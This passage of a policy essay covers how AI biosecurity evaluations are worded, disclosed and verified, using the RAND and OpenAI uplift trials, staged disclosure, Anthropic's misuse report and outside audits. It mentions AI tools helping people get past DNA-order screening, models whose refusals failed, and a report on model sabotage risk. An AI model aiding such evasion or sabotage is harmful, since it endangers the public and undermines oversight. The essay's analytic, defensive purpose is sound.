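Two statements from January 2024 illustrate this. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) described a RAND trial in which 12 teams of three researchers had seven weeks to plan a fictional attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Experts rated the plans for biological and operational feasibility, and RAND combined the ratings into a viability score from 1 to 9.

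Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, so if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. RAND's figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the chatbots may have made the plans worse or improved them by most of a point. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the trial could detect only changes of about one point or more, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large.

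The trial also couldn't measure uplift for novices. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or chatbots produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. Both had a chatbot, and no similar team worked without one, so nobody knows whether the chatbots helped them. RAND didn't name the two models, and their safeguards were on. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet.

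RAND described this result in several ways. The most cautious was that it "could not disprove the existence of risk". But RAND also concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' abilities, and wrote in the abstract that using them "did not measurably change the risk". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a stronger conclusion, that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might overstate the result, because the trial had tested only planning. A reader who saw only the strongest version would not know that the evidence came from comparing eight teams with four.

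The result also applied only to models available in summer 2023. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, concluded that models could already guide motivated users. The two publications have contradictory headlines, but their findings are compatible because they concern different models and use different methods.

### OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift"

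OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them had internet access, and half also had GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five tasks, which OpenAI did not publish because it considered them hazardous. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI summarized this as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

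The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version with its safeguards. The students may have gained less because they knew less biology or because the model refused to help, and the published averages can't separate these explanations.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the test that mattered, because the study was meant to find out whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. In his view, OpenAI did not need to correct for searching through many possible effects.

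Marcus is right about the main comparison, though some of his other arguments are weaker. He cites a fourfold increase on one task, where 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's score of concern, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least this favorable to it would still occur about 17% of the time, and he chose this task from five. He also notes that more experts reached that score with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins landing the same way. But the same people did all five tasks, so one unusually strong group could have produced the whole pattern.

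OpenAI had anticipated part of the criticism. It warned in the original publication that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, while missing a real danger could be much worse. It also interpreted its results, though not statistically significant, as a sign that the research version might help experts find information, which was fairer than reporting only "not significant".

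The words "at most" are harder to defend because they imply an upper limit, while 0.88 was only the best estimate of the experts' gain, and the true gain could have been larger. OpenAI also said it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous, so it had no standard for calling one "mild".

Others then changed the wording again. A newsletter item, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, reported "negligible additional risk" that someone could build a weapon. A news report, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), described the risk as at most slight. OpenAI had measured the accuracy of written answers, not anyone's chance of building a weapon.

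### Setting the smallest effect that would matter

A statistically significant result is one that would be unlikely if the model made no difference. Small trials often miss real effects, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the model made no difference.

The novices' interval of −3.0 to 7.0 points would justify saying either "we found no significant uplift" or "we could not rule out meaningful uplift". The second wording, which is close to how Bengio and colleagues describe developers' tests in 2025, would worry most readers, while the first would reassure them.

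To claim "no meaningful uplift", a verifier should first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, called the equivalence margin. It can make the claim only if the whole interval lies below that margin. Suppose the verifier chose a margin of five percentage points before testing Model Y. The table shows what it could conclude about novices if larger trials had found the same success rates of 6% and 8%.

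| People in each group | 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion with a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −3.0 to 7.0 | Can't tell whether the uplift is large enough to matter |
| 600 | −0.9 to 4.9 | Any uplift is too small to matter |
| 6,000 | 1.1 to 2.9 | The uplift is real but too small to matter |

The last row is statistically significant and still supports "no meaningful uplift", while the first row is not significant and doesn't support it. Standard equivalence tests use a slightly narrower 90% interval, but with 200 people in each group that would still reach 6.2 points. After the trial with 600 people in each group, the verifier could write:

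> For people without laboratory experience, Model Y with its safeguards off raised the success rate on our test task by less than 5 percentage points compared with internet search alone (95% interval −0.9 to 4.9). Before the trial, we chose 5 points as the smallest increase that would matter.

Another verifier could show this to be wrong by running a larger trial and finding an increase of eight points.

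If the verifier had waited for the results and then chosen a margin of eight points, even the smallest trial would have seemed to show no meaningful uplift. Margins expressed as ratios can also be too generous. If the success rate with the internet alone is 6%, a verifier using the fivefold margin that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example could dismiss a fourfold increase to 24%.

The right margin depends on how much additional harm people would accept, so no statistical formula can supply it. If 20 people attempted something dangerous, a five-percentage-point increase in their success rate would mean one more success on average, assuming the test task predicts success at the real one. A verifier should therefore explain its choice of margin, so that readers who would accept less risk can compare the interval with a margin of their own.

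RAND could have made a stronger claim if it had set a margin in advance for what counts as a meaningful improvement. Its interval ended at about +0.8 points on a nine-point scale, so with a margin of one point it could have ruled out a meaningful improvement for teams like those in its main comparison. Whether one point is a sensible margin is debatable, but readers would have known which margin the claim relied on.

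Some developers may already set such limits privately. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first described its decisions as holistic and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Private limits may constrain a company's staff, but readers can't use them to interpret a verdict.

### Phrases in the 2026 system cards

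Anthropic's recent system cards are more specific about who might benefit from a model, but they still rely on undefined words for how much.

| Model and date | Who might benefit | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Attackers who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons | "limited" |
| Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards, June 2026 | Well-resourced attackers | "significantly" |
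| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Someone with a basic technical background | "meaningfully" |

These descriptions don't necessarily rank as limited, then meaningful, then significant, because they concern different people and Anthropic doesn't put them on a common scale. Its formal definition of the lower threshold, CB-1, uses "significantly help", while the *System card* for Mythos 5.1 uses "meaningfully help" for the same threshold in its summary. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic intended a difference.

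In the summary, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", which sounds more certain than the precautionary verdict in the detailed discussion. Anthropic adds that it holds its judgment "with some uncertainty", but that phrase could apply to CB-1, to the higher threshold or to both.

### Words for probability

Intelligence agencies have struggled with similar wording for decades. In 1951, American analysts warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later told a State Department official that he had meant a chance of about 65%, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, he proposed fixed meanings for such words, with "probable" meaning about 75%, give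 or take 12 points.

The US intelligence community now has such a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 version defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, "unlikely" as 20% to 45%, and "likely" as 55% to 80%. A verifier that followed the standard could describe a 40% chance of dangerous uplift as "unlikely", which would probably surprise most readers.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable something is, while confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. Analysts may not combine the two in one sentence, because readers could easily confuse "we have low confidence that the model is dangerous" with "the model is probably safe". Instead of "some uncertainty", an AI developer could write: "The model is very unlikely (5% to 20%) to have crossed the threshold. Our confidence in this estimate is low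 because only a few specialists tested the model." (The figures are invented.)

Publishing a list of definitions isn't enough. In a 2019 experiment led by Bonnie Wintle, 924 people interpreted sentences containing the directive's terms. Without a guide, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets beside each word raised the figure to 66%. Letting people open a table of definitions or see the range in a pop-up made no substantial difference.

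Readers' opinions can also affect how they interpret a word like "unlikely". David Budescu and colleagues found that people tended to read probability words in climate change reports as closer to 50% than intended, and that their interpretations varied with their views on climate change. Readers who already fear AI risk may well interpret "unlikely" differently from those who dismiss it.

These findings are about words for probability. Words for the size of an effect, such as "mild" and "limited", don't even have an official scale, so the verifier has to supply one.

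### The case for staying vague

Exact wording can be dangerous. A statement that Model Y nearly doubled graduates' success at a named laboratory task would show attackers who benefits from the model and at which task, while "some uplift" would reveal much less.

Most of the danger comes from naming the task. A verifier can call it "our test task" and still disclose the participants' background, the comparison and the margin. If the success rates might encourage attackers, the verifier can publish only the margin and whether the interval was below it, above it or included it. The verifier should choose this format before testing, so that the choice doesn't hint at the result.

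The other defense is that numbers can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. If a few specialists talked to a model for a week and disagreed, "an uplift of 12.4%" would be far too precise, and "limited" might be a fair description of their impressions. But reporting that their estimates ranged from 5% to 40% would convey their disagreement much better than "limited" does, without false precision.

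There is also some evidence that precise forecasts can reflect real knowledge. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events into broad categories like those analysts express in words, the forecasts became less accurate, especially those from the best forecasters. But the forecasters' questions had clear answers within months or a few years, and they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had comparable practice at estimating how much an AI model would help with a biological weapon, so verifiers should give wide ranges and explain what they are based on.

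## Releasing findings in stages

Even a carefully worded finding can do harm if it comes out before anyone has had a chance to act on it. Verifiers can reduce this risk through staged release, giving findings first to people who can act on them and later to wider audiences. The idea comes from software security, where researchers often discover flaws in products that millions of people use.

### How software researchers disclose a flaw

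Software researchers call their procedure coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually works like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software.
2. The company acknowledges the report and checks that the flaw is real.
3. The company writes a fix, called a patch.
4. The finder sets a deadline, after which it will publish even if there is no patch.
5. The company releases the patch with a public notice telling users to install it.
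6. The finder publishes the technical details once users have had time to update.

Google employs a team, Project Zero, to look for flaws in widely used software. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, a company has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes on day 90. A company that needs slightly longer can ask for 14 extra days, and the details then come out on day 120. When attackers are already using a flaw, the company gets only 7 days to release a patch.

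Without a deadline, a company could keep postponing the repair of a flaw its customers don't know about, and attackers might find the flaw on their own in the meantime. By early 2020, companies were meeting a 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported to them, according to Security Magazine. The figure doesn't show how many they would have fixed as quickly without a deadline.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of notifying the public earlier about flaws it finds. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the names of the company and product, the report date and the deadline (Willis, 2025). It adds no technical details, and Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The main purpose is to help companies that build the flawed software into their own products, because they are often slow to pass on a patch that already exists.

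These notices are very short. In one entry on its *Reporting Transparency* list, Google Project Zero discloses only that it reported something about Apple's macOS Frameworks on October 30, 2026, and that the deadline expires on January 28, 2027. But readers know when to expect more, and can hold both Apple and Project Zero to that date.

### Why biology needs different rules

A deadline suits a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can repair its safeguards in days or weeks. OpenAI restored GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals before releasing the model, eighteen days after SecureBio reported the problem. Once a developer has replaced the faulty version, outsiders can no longer use it, so describing the failure is fairly safe. The verifier should still warn other developers first, since their models may have the same weakness. It should also never publish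 the model's hazardous answers.

People can keep using their copies of a downloadable model, so a weakness in it will be as useful to attackers after 900 days as after 90. The important deadline is therefore the model's release date, because until then the developer can still retrain the model or decide not to publish it.

Some biological weaknesses have no fix. If testers found that a model could devise a threat for which no vaccine or treatment existed, the developer could stop that model from discussing it, but the threat would remain possible, and countermeasures might take years to develop.

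In these cases the verifier can't credibly threaten to publish. At Project Zero's 2020 rate, about 23 of every 1,000 reported flaws would miss the deadline. Publishing those 23 may be acceptable in software if the threat of publication speeds up the other 977 repairs, but in biology publishing even one could contribute to a catastrophe. A developer that knows the verifier would never publish such a finding has little reason to fear the deadline. The verifier therefore needs a threat it is willing to carry out, such as announcing that the developer missed the deadline, without describing the weakness.

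The verifier can publish the details by a deadline or only after a specified event, called a release condition. The choice depends on whether defenders can remove the danger and how predictable the repair is.

| Finding | Can defenders remove the danger? | Rule for publishing details |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model's safeguard fails | Usually, within days or weeks | Deadline |
| DNA suppliers' checks miss dangerous orders | Yes, but many companies must act | Release condition: suppliers have installed a fix |
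| A downloadable model's safeguard fails | Not in copies people already have | Release condition: other defenses make the weakness much less useful |
| A model devises a threat with no countermeasure | Perhaps not for years | Possibly never |

Release conditions are easy to set too low. Even if 45 out of 50 DNA suppliers have installed a fix, an attacker needs only one of the other five. A condition may also never be met, so the verifier should set regular review dates and announce on each date whether it is still waiting.

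### A proposal for reporting dangerous abilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues adapt the software procedure to AI. They include substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons among dual-use capabilities, and they divide the work among three groups.

Finders, such as AI developers and independent researchers, report evidence of a dangerous ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator decides which reports deserve attention and passes those to defenders, who are mainly government agencies organized into working groups but also include AI companies and other businesses that can help. Defenders might investigate further, strengthen a safeguard or start work on a countermeasure.

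In one scenario, someone improves an open-source biological design tool enough to meaningfully help people design pathogens. There is no quick patch, but early reports let governments track the tool's progress and gradually develop countermeasures. This is a good reason to report a weakness even when the developer can't fix it.

The system would depend on finders knowing what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies worried about liability might then send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while others might stay silent because they weren't sure the law would protect them. The proposal therefore calls for a common vocabulary for reporting and sorting findings. The proposal was also meant to strengthen a reporting duty under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked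 in January 2025.

O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before information becomes public, but a deadline limits that time. A coordinator that received every report and never published anything could serve defenders well but leave the public with no way to judge its work. It could avoid this by publishing, twice a year, how many reports it had received and how many had led to action.

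### The Paraphrase Project

The best example of staged release in AI biology began in 2023, when Microsoft researchers discovered that AI tools could help people get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They told a few trusted contacts, including US officials, and assembled a response team like those that handle software security emergencies. *The Paraphrase Project*, the team's summary, explains that the team tested and improved screening methods with four DNA suppliers.

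Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with outside partners. Around July 2024, the team shared the weakness and the fixes with suppliers worldwide through an industry group that now has more than 40 members. The team released a preliminary paper in December 2024 and a fuller one in *Science* in October 2025.

Bruce Wittmann, who helped discover the flaw, recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. Deciding what to publish took another year and a half to nearly two years. A standard 90-day disclosure deadline would have been far too short. Counted from late October 2023, when Microsoft finished its first report, it would have made the details public in January 2024, about six months before the team alerted suppliers worldwide.

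The team put its sensitive data and software under controlled access at IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, which holds them in three tiers according to how much they could help someone planning harm. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and an expert committee reviews each request. Approved researchers sign agreements that include confidentiality terms, while rejected applicants get a list of reasons and can reply.

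Microsoft also planned for the distant future, which is unusual. The agreement provides for opening material to the public when the risk subsides. Such a promise means little unless someone will still be responsible for deciding when release is safe. The agreement therefore also provides for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes, and Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the program running.

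### How reviewers disagreed

The team got contradictory advice about what was hazardous. Some experts wanted it to publish everything so that others could reproduce the work and build defenses. Others thought such information should not be shared at all because the possible consequences were too severe. When the team submitted its paper to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the details it had withheld.

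James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience and worked on the project, discussed the problem at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He had found that reviewers' opinions depended on their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious could have outsized influence because authors kept removing content until every reviewer was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment without making the material to test how dangerous it was.

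Requiring every reviewer's approval can remove a great deal of harmless information. If ten reviewers judge independently and each has a 20% chance of objecting to a harmless passage, it has only an 11% chance of being approved. Adding reviewers would make the review look more thorough, but it would also make passages more likely to be removed, however dangerous they actually are.

Another speaker at the workshop, Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale, had a better experience. His company asked reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily. The narrower question probably helped, though his case may also have been less contentious. The Microsoft team eventually did something similar by asking how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do. As a result, the *Science* paper contained much more information than the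 preliminary version.

Even after this work, nobody knew how serious the original weakness had been. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* points out that the study had involved no laboratory testing. The fixes also may not last. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues returned to the subject in July 2026 in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, and Diggans has suggested repeating the original study every six months. A verifier that publishes details because a fix is in place should therefore keep checking that the fix still works.

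### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A recent announcement shows how companies can publicize a finding while keeping its content secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods or say how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

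Defenders didn't need the details, because they could switch to newer standards based on different mathematics, as US agencies had already urged on December 2. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes practical advice, such as inventorying older encryption and identifying equipment that can't be updated. In biology, such a convenient replacement is seldom available. People can't switch to a different immune system, although officials can ask DNA suppliers to update their software without explaining why.

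The first notices left too much to guesswork. One said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while another described a "significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The statements are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers had to work that out.

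A more worrying confusion was about the solution. Otto linked the warning to papers Anthropic had published earlier that week, which had slightly reduced the company's long-term confidence in two of the newer standards. Readers could have concluded that the government was recommending the same encryption that was vulnerable. Three days later, the companies explained that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to those papers and did not affect the new standards. The first notice could have included that explanation and saved defenders some doubt.

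Waiting had not prevented speculation either. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* that prominent cryptographers formed an independent group in late November to advise on disclosing such discoveries. An Anthropic engineer accidentally encouraged more speculation by sharing the group's website. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the group, later warned that some rumors about AI labs were exaggerated and others were wrong. Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), agrees that many of the rumors were unfounded, although the labs did have unpublished findings.

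The most useful evidence in the companies' statement is their promise to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that US and British authorities were aiming for the start of 2031. Such a hurried change is expensive, so the promise suggests that the companies take the weaknesses seriously. Outsiders can also check part of it by seeing which encryption the companies' websites use.

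Outsiders cannot check the claim that the weaknesses were reported "promptly", because the discovery dates were withheld. An independent reviewer could have confirmed, without revealing the dates or anything about the method, that each company reported its findings within, say, 14 days.

The announcement created an attention hazard, since attackers now know that older encryption has weaknesses worth looking for. That risk seems acceptable when so many organizations need to act. In July 2026, Anthropic had been able to say much more about two other discoveries, because neither affected any system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) names the methods it had learned to attack.

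### What to publish at each stage

A biology verifier should publish the same first notice after every assessment, whatever it found. It can't simply copy Project Zero's first notice, because naming a model only when it has an unfixed weakness would direct attackers to it. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers also keep findings of this kind from the public, even when they are anonymous.

| Stage | Public notice | Kept private |
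|---|---|---|
| The verifier delivers its findings | Date of delivery; date of the next notice | Whether it found a problem |
| The developer responds or misses a deadline | Overall verdict; whether required changes are complete; who checked them; anything users or defenders should do | Any unfixed weakness |
| A fix is in place and the waiting period is over, or the release condition is met | Kind of safeguard that failed; results before and after; dates of discovery, report and repair; how researchers can request more | Hazardous answers; methods that still work on other models |
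| The verifier decides to withhold details indefinitely | In a yearly report: number of such findings, general reasons, who holds them and the next review date | The findings |

The yearly report should appear even when the number is zero, and should cover many models so that readers can't connect a finding to a particular model.

The hardest decision is whether to announce a missed deadline, because doing so reveals that a weakness remains. If the model is hosted, the verifier should usually announce it after warning the government. The developer can then restrict the model, and attackers learn only that some problem exists. If the model is downloadable, public pressure on the developer can't fix the copies people already have, so it may be better to tell only governments and the companies that host the model.

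### Whether staging lets developers delay bad news

Releasing findings in stages gives a developer a respectable reason to keep quiet. The developer could call a repair unfinished until after a product launch, or keep consulting experts until the affected model was obsolete. The Rupture Brief objects that only two AI companies, and the officials they consult, are learning where online encryption is weak.

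In the Paraphrase Project, more than a year passed between the discovery and the first public paper, and the delay seems to have been justified. This is only partly reassuring, because the weakness was in other organizations' screening software and Microsoft had little to gain by hiding it. A developer that finds a weakness in its own model may lose customers by disclosing it.

Involving the government doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The NSA, for example, helps protect American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it could have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. Officials might also want to avoid embarrassing a company whose model they had approved.

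The verifier should therefore control the timetable. It could allow the developer one extension and later publish its length and the reason for it. It should also eventually publish the main dates for every assessment, so that outsiders can compare delays. If reassuring findings took 20 days to appear and alarming ones took 90, some of the difference might reflect the time needed for repairs. But if the repairs took only 10 days, the developer or the verifier would need to explain the rest of the difference.

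An independent group could settle disputes over extensions. IBBIS already wants to help AI developers warn the people who need to respond before a discovery becomes public, and the new cryptography group offers similar advice in its field. But neither group can act on a finding it hasn't heard about, and no deadline starts if a developer's staff discover a weakness and the company tells nobody.

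## Letting outsiders check evidence they cannot see

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its models for research that could support biological weapons development. The evidence was unusual because it came from real users rather than tests, and Anthropic knew of no other company that had published anything similar. But outsiders could check almost none of it, so they had to trust Anthropic's account. Several methods can reduce this need for trust, though each proves less than it may seem to.

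### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of the biological cases concerned viruses, and two concerned venoms and toxins. For each, Anthropic described the general aim of the research, how the users had hidden their location or identity, and what the models had done for them. In one case it judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical, because its filters had confined the researcher to older, weaker models. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

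Anthropic's policy was to withhold the institutions, the countries, and the specific biological agents or techniques. It explained that the users were working scientists whom it was not accusing of intending harm, and that identifying them could put them in danger. This is a good reason to withhold names, but Anthropic applied the policy unevenly. It named several viruses and described the kinds of research that its filters let through by design, which an attacker could use more easily than the name of a laboratory. The hacking chapters list web addresses and malicious programs that other investigators can look up, but the biology chapter contains nothing comparable.

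After investigating one of the virus cases, Anthropic shared more of its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities than with the public. The operator had also used another company's model, so that company could look for the same operator in its own records. If it publicly confirmed Anthropic's account, readers would have a second source.

Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two outside experts reviewed the report before its release: Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They may have reviewed it without reading the users' conversations. Weber described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which went well beyond Anthropic's own claim. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of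 threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

Other experts were more cautious. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons program. To judge that, he would look at the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence about the country. Readers would need the withheld names to look up most of this. Another expert, who asked for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate scientists evading geographic blocks to get the help their American and European colleagues already had.

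News reports made Anthropic's findings sound firmer than they were. Several headlines said Anthropic had "blocked" the research. Its filters stopped the original requests in one case, but the operator returned within days of being banned, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research. In three other cases, the filters hardly interfered, and Anthropic banned the accounts after finding them. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, also described all 35 research efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. Anyone can correct these mistakes by reading Anthropic's report, but finding similar mistakes in the report itself would require access to the underlying records.

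Anthropic also had interests at stake. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public that fall, and the company used the cases to argue for offering advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. These interests don't make the cases doubtful, but they are reasons to want an outside check.

### Repeating the test

When the evidence is a test result, a second verifier can rerun the test on the same version of the model. If the two scores are similar, the first team probably didn't invent the result or make a careless mistake. Rerunning the test doesn't show that the test is good, because any flaw in the questions or answer key will affect both scores.

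In an invented example, a verifier examines 100 dangerous models and misses 20. It misses 10 because the exam doesn't cover what makes them dangerous, and 10 of the other 90 because the testers make mistakes. A second team that repeats the exam and makes its own, unrelated mistakes would catch about 9 of the 10 that the first testers missed by mistake, but none of the 10 that the exam doesn't cover, so the two teams together would still miss about 11. If the second team wrote a different exam that was equally good and had unrelated weaknesses, together they would miss only about 4.

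The second team should therefore rerun part of the original test to check the published number, and spend the rest of its time on its own test. Both teams should agree in advance to publish their results, even if the results conflict. They also need the developer to keep the version the first team tested, even if the developer replaces it before launch, as OpenAI did with the early GPT-6.2 Astra.

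Repeating a hazardous test exposes more people to its content. A verifier can limit this by choosing a second team that already handles similar material, such as a government institute.

### Asking a cleared panel to read the file

Anthropic's five cases can't be rerun, so the main way to check them is to read the records. A cleared panel is a small group of outsiders allowed to read the private records and publish a conclusion about them.

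METR has done similar work on Anthropic's reports about non-biological risks. In October 2025, it compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. This led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

A later review was much less favorable. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR, Anthropic also gave it a private document with an internal review of the argument and some internal monitoring results. METR (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR's favorable reviews are more informative now that readers know it will publish an unfavorable one.

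A panel can establish that the file supports the public statement. It can't establish that the file is complete, because the company might have left out the records that contradict it. The panel can reduce this problem by choosing its own sample from a full list of records, though it still depends on the company for the list. A panel on a report like Anthropic's might write (the example is invented):

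> We are three biologists with security clearances. Company X gave us a list of its 60 investigations, and we chose 12 to read in full. The records supported the company's description in 11 of them, but in the other the company had overstated how much its model helped. One of us thought two of the projects were ordinary vaccine research. We could not search the company's systems ourselves.

This gives an attacker no names or methods, and another panel could contradict it by reading the same 12 files.

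The company shouldn't choose the panel alone, since it could pick people who already agree with it. A government institute or a scientific academy could appoint some of the members. A security clearance only means that someone is trusted with secrets, so the panel should also disclose its members' financial ties to the company.

### Working inside the company

Embedded assessors can search for records that a company didn't think to hand over or didn't want to. They have access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices, so they can test its systems, question its staff, and compare what they find with its documents. METR thought some of the weaknesses it found while working inside Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's systems.

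Charnock and colleagues' September 2026 proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally. For biology, an embedded assessor could look for unreported test runs and ask whether any staff disagreed with the verdict. Finding neither would make the published record more credible, but would not show that the tests measured real danger.

Companies can still influence what assessors see. Staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and a company that decides when assessments happen may invite assessors only when it expects favorable findings. Charnock and colleagues therefore favor having assessors present continuously. Where that isn't possible, they suggest regular visits, plus extra visits after serious incidents. Unannounced visits, which nuclear inspectors already make, would give a company less time to prepare but are harder to arrange securely.

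How much the public gains depends on what the assessors can publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four degrees of disclosure.

| Degree of disclosure | What the public learns | What readers still can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | Whether an assessment took place |
| Statement that it occurred | Company, purpose and dates | What the assessors found |
| Summary report | Also scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Whether the evidence supports the findings |
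| Detailed report | Also methods, specific findings, supporting evidence and open questions | Whatever the redactions hide |

A statement that an assessment occurred may do more harm than good, because readers can easily take it as approval. In biology, assessors will often be unable to safely publish more than a summary of hazardous findings, but they could still describe their access and methods in detail.

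Some agreements would also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the visit. The clause could persuade a reluctant company to take part, but readers who know about it will reasonably suspect bad news whenever only the purpose and dates appear. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with findings that developers cannot block.

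### Running a private test on a private model

Sometimes the verifier fears that the developer will train on its test questions, and the developer fears that the verifier will leak its model. Secure computing lets them run the test without seeing each other's files. One approach uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read.

1. The verifier and the developer agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and calculate a score. Both inspect its code.
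2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed record of exactly what it has loaded.
3. Both sides check the record. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the verifier does the same with the questions.
4. The program runs the test, and only the score leaves the enclave.

If the hardware is sound, the result proves that this program produced this score from these questions and this model. It doesn't prove that the developer supplied the model it sells, although the enclave can also output a code that identifies the model's files, which an inspector could compare with the public version. It also doesn't show that the questions were good or that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Drawing them out is especially difficult here because testers usually improve their prompts by reading the model's answers, which they can't do if the enclave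 releases only a score.

Pilots so far have shown that the method works on material that nobody needed to protect. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran one with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, using a public model and public questions as stand-ins for secret ones. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built the Attestable Audits system and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download. A developer would take a much larger risk by putting its best unreleased model into an enclave. Researchers also showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets from several widely used enclaves with inexpensive equipment. Both sides therefore still have to trust whoever guards the machine.

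For now, secure computing seems best suited to repeating a fixed test. Its main advantage is that a second verifier could rerun a colleague's secret test without learning the questions.

### Sealing a report with a cryptographic commitment

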